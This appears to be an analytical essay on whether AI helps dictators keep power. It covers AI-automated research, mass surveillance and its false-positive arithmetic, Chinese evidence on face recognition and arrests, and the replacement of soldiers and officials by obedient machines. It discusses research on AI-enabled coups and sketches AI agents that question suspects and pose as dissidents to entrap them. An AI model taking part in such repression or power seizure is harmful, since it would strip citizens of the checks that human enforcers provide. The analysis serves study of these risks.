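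Competition between states can cancel a military advantage without weakening a dictator's control at home. Amodei warns that several powers could hold one another in check while each used AI to repress its own people, who would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

### What human-level AI would add

Human-level AI would remove the limit in the arrest example, because no step would have to wait for a person. It would also allow AI research to continue without people. Dafoe describes a feedback process in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. Whether this process sustains itself depends on the size of each gain relative to the one before. If every improvement makes possible another half as large, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to twice the first one (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each makes possible another at least as large, progress continues until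 something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. Forecasts of explosive progress, including one by Cunningham and co-authors in 2026, rely on AI systems soon doing AI research themselves.

AI developers report that their systems are rapidly taking on more of the work of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's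 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

How much this speeds up research is harder to establish. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from the same data that coding agents have at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the code is as good and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. When outside researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind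 two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Gains in researchers' productivity have not yet clearly sped up AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no recent jump. Anthropic likewise found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. One likely reason is that experiments also need computing power, which engineers do not gain by writing code faster.

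Experts still disagree about whether fully automated research is on its way or whether today's tools are a more mundane extension of earlier ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about this question. But AI may not need to automate research fully to have large effects. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. Such a speed-up might give a government a lead over its rivals, but they would have a better chance of catching up if it did not sustain itself.

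### Surveillance, cyber operations and the workforce

AI short of human level could probably have comparable effects on surveillance. Reading a country's messages divides into millions of separate tasks, and one ministry can run the system. The surveillance Amodei describes relies on AI that can break into almost any computer, but a state that already controls the telephone and internet companies would not need to break in to read much of what its people write. Human-level AI would understand the messages better, but it would probably make a larger difference in arresting the suspects the state identified.

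In cyber operations, less capable AI might match the effects of human-level AI for a time. An attack can take place almost entirely on computers, so fewer human steps slow it down, and copies of the AI can keep trying until one succeeds. But a government would have to keep finding new flaws as its targets fixed the old ones. A government with self-sustaining research might stay ahead of its targets for years, while a rival could catch up within months if the government lacked such research.

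Replacing part of a workforce with AI would not have strategic effects comparable to replacing all of it. AI that did 90 percent of a country's work might make the remaining workers up to ten times as productive, and a ruler could use the proceeds to buy a great deal of loyalty. But he would still depend on the people who did the other 10 percent, and each of them would have more power over him than before, because a much smaller group could halt the whole economy by striking.

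## Watching citizens and officials

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million people. Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020), which gives these figures, argues that AI lets dictators watch more people with far fewer staff, because software can read text messages without being paid a wage. Dictators must pay for the computers, but they probably still save money. However, a ruler can know a great deal about his people and still not know which of them will overthrow him. The Stasi's files did not save the East German regime, which began to collapse in autumn 1989.

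### Known and unknown suspects

Police can search for a particular man with little more than his photograph or identity number. Chinese police make many such searches through the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance network that the central government began funding in 2001. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes how the network tracks blacklisted petitioners, people who take grievances over the heads of local officials. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts his local police, who send officers to stop him. The software does not have to infer his opinions. If it identifies the wrong man, an officer can discover the error by checking his identity card.

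Predicting which of a million unremarkable people will turn against the government is much harder than matching a face to a photograph, because police can learn what distinguishes dissidents only from those who have already revealed themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can strengthen a regime that already has a suspect, but doubt that it can reliably pick suspects out of the general population.

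### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts disloyalty gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a suspect. Lowering the cutoff helps the police catch more real opponents, but it also leads them to harass more innocent people, who may turn against the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The problem is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose that a population of one million contains 100 of them, and that a test is right 99 percent of the time about threats and harmless people alike. It flags 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999 false positives. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people on the list is a threat. In general, if a fraction *b* of the population are threats and the test is right with probability *a*, the share of flagged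 people who are threats is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *a* is extremely close to 1. Accuracy alone is nearly meaningless here, because a program that cleared everyone without checking anyone would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

The police could arrest all 10,098 people and make enemies of their families. They could investigate them instead, but if each case took an officer a week, that would keep about 200 officers busy for a year. Or they could raise the cutoff. If this reduced the false positives to 100 but missed 40 of the threats, the list would shrink to 160 names, and the government might wrongly believe it had dealt with all its opponents.

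### Whether better AI would help

The number of false alarms depends on the accuracy of the test, which better AI could raise. A test that was right 99.99 percent of the time would flag practically all 100 threats and only about 100 other people. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they say that better AI will not solve the problem because no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events.

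A ruler could get a similar result without a better test if he could run a second, independent check of the same accuracy on everyone the first one flagged. The second check would still flag about 98 of the 99 threats and 100 of the 9,999 others, so roughly half the people still flagged would be real threats. A third check would leave 97 threats and one innocent person.

That calculation assumes that a person whom one check wrongly flags is no more likely than anyone else to fail the next. In practice, some innocent people look guilty on any record the police might consult. A woman whose brother is an exiled dissident will have suspicious phone calls, suspicious bank transfers and suspicious travel. If half of the false positives are people like her, further checks do much less good:

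| Checks in a row | Real threats still flagged | Others still flagged if errors are independent | Others still flagged if half of them fail every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | about 5,050 |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | about 5,000 |

The same can happen with real threats. A plotter who never carries a phone may escape every check that relies on phone data.

A human reviewer should provide a more independent check than a second program reading the same files, but only if the reviewer does more than approve whatever the software recommends. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by police, armies and welfare agencies, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. It found that abuse was easier partly because users followed human oversight procedures so loosely that the oversight had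 no effect. Careful review brings back the original problem, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, because alerts pile up faster than people can read them.

Police can also reduce the proportion of false alarms by testing a smaller group in which organisers are more common. Suppose they arrest several organisers and test the 1,000 people in their phone contacts, of whom 50 are also organisers. The 99 percent test would flag nearly all 50 and only about ten others. Much of AI's value to a secret police force may therefore come from searching the contacts of known suspects.

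Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a ruler must always trade false positives against false negatives. How much this matters depends on how many errors remain, and most dictators could tolerate 100 false positives in a population of a million. A harder problem is that the number of threats changes. Most of the people who shouted down Ceauşescu in Bucharest were probably not planning to overthrow him a month earlier, so testing individuals then could not have identified them as threats.

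### Evasion and spoiled data

People who know that the police are watching for certain words or movements learn to avoid them. They invent slang, leave their phones at home and move from public posts to private chats. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite protesters in Hong Kong, who used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and demonstrators in China in 2022, who held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. A system trained on people's past behaviour may therefore become unreliable within a month.

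Evading surveillance also makes it harder for the opposition to organize. A movement whose members leave their phones at home has more trouble recruiting strangers or gathering a crowd at short notice. Surveillance can therefore help a ruler even when it detects no one.

The political scientist Eddie Yang has found a further problem with training AI to censor. In an experiment with data on censorship in China, AI was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression, according to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that frightened people censor themselves or write in code, so a model is trained on few examples of the speech it is supposed to catch. The loss of accuracy was larger in times of crisis, when people begin to say what they really think and the ruler most needs censorship.

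Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes an experiment in which Yang trained a model to recognize forbidden speech. Adding more of the same data barely improved the model's accuracy. Accuracy improved significantly when he trained it on what Chinese-language users wrote about similar subjects on Twitter, where the Chinese state could not censor them. Repression makes the data that a regime collects at home less useful, and free speech abroad partly makes up for this. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author call for research on this flow of data between democracies and dictatorships. Recognizing forbidden speech is easier, however, than predicting who will join a revolt.

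A ruler might settle for knowing a town's overall mood instead of each resident's intentions. Random errors matter less for this purpose, since mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out. But fear pushes answers in the same direction, so more computing power does not remove the dictator's dilemma. If 60 percent of a town opposes the government and half of them hide it, software that takes messages at face value will report 30 percent opposition whether it reads a thousand messages or a million.

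### Face recognition and unrest in China

The most careful evidence that surveillance AI reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for face recognition. Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, AI purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter.

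Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI might also have the most protests, even if the AI reduced unrest. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which affects whether protests happen, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, but is not affected by police purchases. They estimated how much unrest each prefecture's weather should have produced, then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already owned more AI.

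A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, although cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference, which counts against the possibility that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers the following year, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

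The main estimate for AI alone is significant only at the 10 percent level, a fairly weak standard, though it is statistically stronger in versions that adjust for population. Although the weather was effectively random, the stock of AI was not, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. Only about a quarter of the events were protests; the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott. Beraja and colleagues also caution against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their study measures local unrest, but a regime can survive a lot of local unrest, and it can fall to a coup even when there is none.

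Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. They note that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, has counted a rising number even as surveillance has grown. This is compatible with AI reducing protests in the places that have most of it, because unpaid wages and land seizures can still push up the national total. Nobody knows how many protests there would have been without the cameras, and Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some.

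### More arrests and less welfare

Xu studies what a government does with better information about its opponents. In his theory, the ruler at first cannot tell radicals from moderates. Not knowing whom to arrest, he spends money on public goods to keep the moderates content so that they do not join the radicals in protest. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, they are easier to arrest, and the ruler can spend less on everyone else.

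To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties that received parts of the Golden Shield system at different times. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. After 2005, counties in the roughly 40 prefectures that had completed this phase spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Each pilot county then had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the rest. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled.

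Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance, as the theory predicts. Xu concludes that citizens of a dictatorship are worse off when their government knows more about them. Together with the coalition theory of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, Xu's results suggest that surveillance can reduce the number of people a ruler has to keep content through spending.

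The gap in political prisoners had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but he cannot tell which from his data. The data cover 1994 to 2017, so they show the effects of databases and cameras more than those of modern AI. Arrests show whom the police believed to be opponents, but not whether the police were right.

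### Whether regimes that watch more last longer

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, compared dictatorships around the world to see how digital repression affects the regimes themselves. They found that it lowers the risk of protest. It was also associated with more torture and imprisonment, so dictators appeared to be using it to target violence better rather than to replace it.

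Frantz and colleagues found a small and statistically insignificant link between digital repression and how long regimes last. Digital repression may have no effect on survival, or an effect too small to detect over a few years in which few regimes fell. The study's measure covers internet shutdowns and online disinformation as well as AI surveillance, so even a strong result would not have isolated the effect of AI. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A regime that is already secure may simply have more money to spend on surveillance.

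Surveillance may reduce protest without helping the regime last much longer, because few protests grow large enough to threaten a government. In Iran, AI-driven cameras used to detect women breaking the dress code did not prevent the uprising of January 2026.

### The health codes

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones. The colour could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. Some people with red codes were quarantined without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors planned to travel there to demand their savings. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them.

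That October someone hung banners attacking the country's "dictator" from a bridge in Beijing, and in November protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening followed by sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

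China's health codes are better evidence of the danger of visible control than of the danger of faulty prediction. Officials apparently knew exactly which people they wanted to stop in Henan, so the depositors were not false positives. People were angry at the lockdowns themselves, and paper passes might have caused similar resentment. The backlash hurt the regime, which gave up the policy but stayed in power.

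Experiments in China suggest that a government can limit backlash by watching people discreetly. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020), Xu reports an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic activity, but digital surveillance did less damage to the students' trust in one another and in the regime. Xu attributes the difference to the absence of a human agent intruding on their private lives. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, reports that support for digital control falls significantly when people learn how it works. It falls most among those who feel that the government has targeted them personally. Rulers may therefore lose less goodwill by using cameras that people forget about than by using controls that people can't overlook,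 such as a red code on their own phones.

Even a ruler whose surveillance misses a lot has a reason to advertise it, because people who believe that he sees everything will police themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is looking. The bluff takes almost no resources to maintain as long as people believe it, but everyone can learn at once from a few conspicuous failures how much the system misses.

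### Watching the people around the ruler

Insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have, so a ruler might gain more from watching his officials than from watching the public. He would also face fewer false alarms, because there are far fewer officials than citizens. Suppose 2,000 officers and senior officials are in a position to overthrow him and five of them are plotting. The 99 percent test would flag all five and about 20 others. He could dismiss everyone flagged and lose only about 20 loyal subordinates.

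The remaining 1,975 would see that loyalty had not protected their colleagues, and some might decide that a coup was safer than waiting their turn. The test would probably also be less accurate, because coups are rare and differ from one another, which leaves a model few examples to learn from. A general who helped set up the surveillance would also know what to avoid writing down.

AI is likely to be more useful for detecting ordinary disobedience than for detecting coups. Officials can slow down an order or leak it to a journalist, and their superiors often cannot tell who did it. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that this partial freedom to disobey has helped civil servants resist abuses of power, and that AI is eroding it. Governments collect more data about their own staff, and AI can combine records from previously separate systems. Illiberal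 leaders can then find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. If she is right, AI could strengthen a ruler's hold on his administration even if it never detects a coup.

Officials can also defend themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials may suppress alerts when their superiors reward calm, or inflate them when superiors reward vigilance. The central government can get around this by collecting information directly from the public. Frantz and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Chinese Communist Party often leaves posts about local corruption uncensored to monitor local officials. But someone still has to act on the system's findings, and that person may be friends with some of the guilty officials.

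Suppose a ruler buys software that compares land registers, bank records and public contracts, and it flags a third of the senior officials in one province for possible corruption. The governor who has to act on the list may find himself or people he relies on among those flagged. He can dismiss the findings as false alarms, which some of them will be, and quietly stop using the software.

The ruler may not want every corrupt official caught, because he rewards his supporters partly by letting them steal. He might prefer to keep the findings on file and use them only against officials who defy him.

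### Agents that read, question and investigate

All of this evidence concerns fairly narrow tools, which match faces, filter text or search databases. Broadly capable autonomous AI could also follow up on what such tools find. An agent might read a suspect's messages, compare them with his bank records, phone his neighbours and write to him posing as a fellow dissident. The calibration dilemma would still apply, because it holds for any test that makes mistakes. But the 10,098 investigations that would occupy 200 officers for a year might need only computing time and a few supervisors.

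Such agents could also make the later checks more independent. A second program that scores the same phone records tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, but an agent that questions people can obtain evidence the records lack. It might learn that the woman with the exiled brother has disagreed with him for years. But agents built on one model would share its blind spots, and the people they questioned would have strong reasons to lie. An agent posing as an organiser might also talk harmless people into plots they would never have started, and report them as threats.

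Yang's findings may apply only partly to large language models. His model learned from censored text, while large language models learn from text from all over the world, much of it uncensored. His result with Twitter data suggests that the uncensored text would help them recognise dissent. But they could not detect opinions that nobody has written down, and they would have to keep up with new slang, as any censor does.

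The Chinese studies make it plausible that easier identification reduces local protest and leads to more arrests. Citizens would probably continue to evade surveillance and officials to obstruct it, since their motives would be the same whatever the technology. But the studies don't show how large an effect AI agents that conduct investigations would have. Face recognition works alongside human police and, in China, a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local party workers, which Carrozza and colleagues stress. The results don't show whether AI could work without these people or would still depend on them for most of its information.

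### How opponents use the same tools

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) write that AI lets security forces search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people can, and that poorer governments can now afford these methods because costs have fallen. They cite a measure of digital repression on which the average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They consider AI a major cause of the rise, though the scores alone do not show this.

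They also argue that the same technologies make it harder for autocrats to hide corruption. In Hungary, exposure of corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced their leaders from office. These examples are better evidence about digital technology in general than about AI, since the protesters relied mainly on phones and social networks. Hungary's government also lost power in an election, a risk that rulers who allow no real contest do not face.

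Opponents have one advantage over the secret police because they know whom to investigate. The police must search a million people for 100 threats, but a journalist investigating corruption can start with a few well-known cabinet ministers, whose houses and companies leave records. AI that can read thousands of company filings could be very useful to a small newsroom, and the police's rare-events problem would hardly arise.

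The Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) warns that activists' slow adoption of AI may be widening the gap between them and the governments they oppose. Cevallos (2025), in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, attributes the governments' lead partly to activists' lack of money and training. Activists also face a difficult choice of model, as Anastasopoulos and Lian explain. The most capable models often run on American companies' servers, so activists who use them must send sensitive data abroad and could lose access without warning. They can run open models on their own machines instead, but firms in authoritarian countries develop many of these, and outsiders cannot easily check them for hidden restrictions.

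Even if citizens had AI as good as the government's, the government would still have more power. If it dislikes what a journalist has found, it can close the company register to the public or arrest her. She can't prevent the arrest, though she can publish the names of the arresting officers.

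## Replacing soldiers, police and officials

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse their orders. A government that wants to arrest a journalist, for example, needs officers who are willing to do it. Several writers argue that AI could remove this check on rulers' power. Their argument assumes that regimes fall when their enforcers refuse orders or change sides, that machines can do the enforcers' work, that machines obey whoever commands them, and that the ruler stays in command of them. If all four premises are true, a ruler with enough machines could stay in power even if his whole population, including his officers, wanted him gone.

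Even dictators depend on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and workers for economic output, which spreads power through society. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace all these people. That person could then ignore strikes and eventually replace even the allies who had helped him to power.

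The AI described in the report is far more capable than the systems of late 2026. It outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, hacking and public administration, and it can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Most of the report is about people who seize power, especially in democracies, but its reasoning about replacing people applies at least as well to a dictator who wants to keep power. He might also benefit from much less capable AI, because he does not have to replace everyone.

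### How many defections a ruler can survive

Imagine a ruler with 100 security units of equal strength who needs at least 60 of them to stay in power. If all 100 are human, he survives as long as no more than 40 percent defect. Now he replaces 50 of them with machine units that always obey. He needs only ten of the remaining 50 human units, so he survives the defection of 80 percent of them. In general, if he has *M* machine units and *M* is no more than 60, the share of his human force that he can afford to lose is

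40 / (100 − *M*)

| Machine units | Human units | Human units he still needs | Share of human units that can defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 percent |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 50 percent |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 67 percent |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 80 percent |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 percent |

In every row where the ruler can still be brought down, it takes 41 defecting units to do it, but these must come from a shrinking number of human units. If each human unit had an independent 50 percent chance of defecting, an all-human force would bring him down about 97 percent of the time. With 50 machine units in the force, the chance would fall to about three in a million.

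Real units do not decide independently, because soldiers watch one another. If a few refuse an order and nobody punishes them, the rest may follow. If all 50 human units defected together, the 50 machine units would not be enough to save the ruler. But an officer who knows that half the force cannot defect has less reason to expect a mutiny to succeed, so he is less likely to start one.

The calculation assumes that any unit can do any job. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 units make arrests, that machines can't do this work, and that the ruler needs at least 20 of the 30. If 11 of them defect, he can no longer make enough arrests, even if the other 70 units are all machines. So a ruler assessing his safety has to consider how much of each essential job machines can do, because the total number of machines could mislead him.

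### Four tests of the enforcers' loyalty

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig. The authorities had some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen ready, although some militiamen had failed to report for duty. The district's acting party leader could not get a clear decision from Berlin and pulled his forces back. The Soviet Union, which had a large army in East Germany, kept it in its barracks. A month later, a border officer in Berlin opened his gate to a crowd after his superiors failed to tell him what to do.

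East Germany's leaders never clearly ordered their forces to shoot protesters in 1989, although the case is often cited as one where enforcers refused to shoot. Perfectly obedient machines would not have fired without an order either. They might still have changed the outcome, because the leaders hesitated partly out of doubt that their own men would obey. But even with such machines, the leaders would have faced the loss of Soviet support and a failing economy.

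Egypt better fits the first premise, that regimes need their enforcers. On 28 January 2011 protesters overwhelmed President Mubarak's police, and he sent the army into Cairo. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and a council of generals took over. An official Egyptian commission later counted at least 846 dead, so some of his enforcers had been willing to kill, but there were too few of them to save him. If Egypt had had armed robots in 2011, the army would probably have owned them, and the generals who abandoned Mubarak would have commanded them. Egypt is therefore also a reason to doubt that a ruler would keep command of the machines.

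When protests began in Syria in March 2011, Bashar al-Assad's forces fired on the protesters. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, and some formed a rebel army. The most important units stayed with Assad. Many of their officers came from his own Alawite minority, and his brother controlled one of the strongest divisions. Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and later the Russian air force made up for much of what he had lost. This is close to the threshold example, with foreign fighters in place of machines. The foreign fighters had no relatives in the crowds and cared little about Syrian public opinion, but they could leave. When rebels attacked in late November 2024, Assad's allies were weaker or busy elsewhere, his army barely fought, and he fled the country within two weeks.

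Iran is the most recent case. Protests over the collapse of the currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January 2026 security forces fired on crowds in many cities while the government cut off the internet. Estimates of the number of people they killed differ by a factor of more than ten:

- The Iranian government gave a total of 3,117 dead, including members of the security forces.
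- The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a group based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still reviewing thousands of other cases.
- *Time* magazine cited two senior officials in Iran's health ministry who said that as many as 30,000 people could have died on those two days.
- Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based in London, put the number at 36,500, citing leaked documents.

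The government had a motive to give a low figure. The agency's count is the best documented, but it probably misses many deaths because it requires evidence for each one and the government had cut communications. Outsiders could not check the documents or the anonymous officials' claims behind the two highest figures. Even the lowest figure is several times the Egyptian death toll. There is no good public evidence that any large unit changed sides.

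Iran's rulers killed thousands of people in two days using the Revolutionary Guards, an armed force that serves the regime and has its own business empire, and the Basij, its volunteer militia. The possibility that soldiers will refuse to kill, which AI is expected to remove, was therefore already a weak check in Iran. Obedient machines would add much more to the power of a ruler like Mubarak, whose army was not willing to kill on that scale, but such a ruler would have to deploy them without being stopped by his own generals.

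The first premise is also too broad, because about a quarter of regimes have ended in elections. An obedient police force might help a ruler cancel or rig an election, but it would not stop him from holding one he wrongly expects to win.

### The last mile

Even if a regime's survival depends on its enforcers, AI can replace them only if machines can do their work. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that AI has given autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The "last mile", a logistics term for the final and often most expensive stretch of a delivery, here refers to the step between identifying a suspect and detaining them.

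Better surveillance could even make a ruler more dependent on the officers who enforce his orders. If new software finds ten times as many suspects, the same officers have ten times as many people to arrest. Some of those suspects will be the officers' neighbours or relatives, and officers who would arrest a stranger may warn someone they know.

Much of the AI that police forces now use helps with the work that comes before an arrest. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that, according to the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, his agency uses biometric software to search terabytes of video quickly and has identified hundreds of suspects. The agency still has to send people to detain them.

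Machines that use force against civilians already exist, but they do only a small part of a police officer's job. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb attached to a remote-controlled robot. Israel's army dropped tear gas from drones on protesters in Gaza in 2018. In 2022 it installed a remote-controlled turret at a checkpoint in Hebron, designed to fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. In all these cases, people decided when to use the weapon.

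Patrol robots have been less impressive. In 2023 New York's police tested a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station. It could not use the stairs, and officers had to accompany it. The police withdrew it after a few months. Robots have become more agile since, but no police force appears to have shown one that can enter a flat, overpower someone who resists and take them to a cell without human help.

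Killing someone from a distance is much easier to automate than arresting him. A drone only has to find a person and hit him. To make an arrest, a machine has to get through a door, distinguish the suspect from anyone else inside and restrain him without killing him. Someone then has to guard and feed him for months. For some years, a ruler who relied on machines might therefore find it easier to kill his opponents than to jail them.

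Armed drones alone would be a clumsy way to rule, because most repression is less violent than a massacre. Chin and colleagues argue that loyal security forces prevent uprisings partly by breaking up small protests early. If a few hundred people gather to complain about bread prices, officers can push them off the square and arrest the organisers. A ruler with only armed drones would have to either leave the crowd alone, which might let it grow, or shoot at it, which might bring out people who had stayed at home. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* lists automated violence as the last of five ways AI could strengthen authoritarian rule, after isolating, distracting, impoverishing and watching people. A ruler who succeeded at the first four would seldom need violence, so a fairly crude machine force might be enough.

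Cost is another obstacle, though perhaps a temporary one. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, a figure that could fall below $1 with mass production. At $18, a robot standing guard day and night would cost about $158,000 a year. Keeping a human at the same post takes at least four people, but in many dictatorships four conscripts cost much less than that. At $1 an hour, the robot would cost under $9,000 a year, and few armies could staff the post for less. The estimate covers only cost, however, and even a cheap robot couldn't replace a police officer if it couldn't control a crowd.

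A program can freeze a bank account, cancel a passport or block a phone by changing a database, without sending anyone to the victim's home. Officials in Henan reportedly used red health codes against the bank depositors in much the same way. The best reply to Lian is that a state controlling payments, travel and communications can seriously harm people with very few henchmen.

Even so, a guard had to stand at the station and turn away travellers with red codes. These codes work better against scattered individuals than against a crowd that has already formed. A code can stop one depositor because he expects the guard to enforce it and other travellers to obey. If 10,000 people walk past the guard together, the government needs many more guards and needs them to use force.

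### Watching and replacing officials

Machines may replace officials before they replace police officers, because office work does not require a robot's body. Gunitsky and Schneier's *The AI Autocrat* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, opens with Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russian state television. Two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, head of the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were not real people, which means they will not protest as Ovsyannikova did. According to Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), Simonyan was pleased that they needed no salary and that the police would never search their homes.

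Gunitsky and Schneier argue that autocrats can use AI to escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them. In *Autocratic Resilience in the Age of AI*, Gunitsky calls these "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". Monitoring lets a ruler hire an able official and still find out if he shirks or steals. Substitution would have AI do the work instead, so the ruler would not have to contend with an able official's ambitions.

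China has already tried a large system for monitoring officials. Gunitsky describes Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky suggests that it probably worked too well. The ruler could have done without any one of those officials but not all of them, and together they had enough influence to get rid of the software.

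The same limit applies to monitoring soldiers, which works well against individual shirkers but much less well against a mutiny. A camera on every rifle could show which soldiers had aimed over the crowd's heads, and fear of being identified might make them aim at the crowd instead. But if a whole battalion refuses to fire, the ruler needs another battalion to arrest several hundred armed men, even if the cameras have identified all of them.

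Some governments have announced plans to replace officials with AI on a large scale. Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or perhaps slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said that autonomous AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years. Gunitsky, who reports both plans, believes that parts of such an automated state are already running in Beijing, Moscow and Abu Dhabi.

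These announcements are weak evidence that either government has become less dependent on its officials. The Russian minister was talking about what AI could do. The UAE has set a 2028 deadline, but its target is a share of operations, not of officials. If a ministry handled a million cases a year and 900,000 were routine renewals of licences and permits, it could automate every renewal and far exceed the target while people still decided the other 100,000. Those remaining cases, including tax disputes, large contracts and requests to investigate a minister's son, would be much more useful than renewals to an official who wanted to obstruct the ruler.

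Automating routine work could still matter a great deal to the government's opponents. A clerk who receives a new list of people forbidden to leave the country can put off using it for a week, or warn a friend whose name is on it. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* treats such quiet disobedience as a restraint on rulers. Software that issues exit permits could apply the list within seconds and wouldn't warn anyone. The ruler would depend somewhat less on clerks, but would still depend on the senior officials who decide what the software does.

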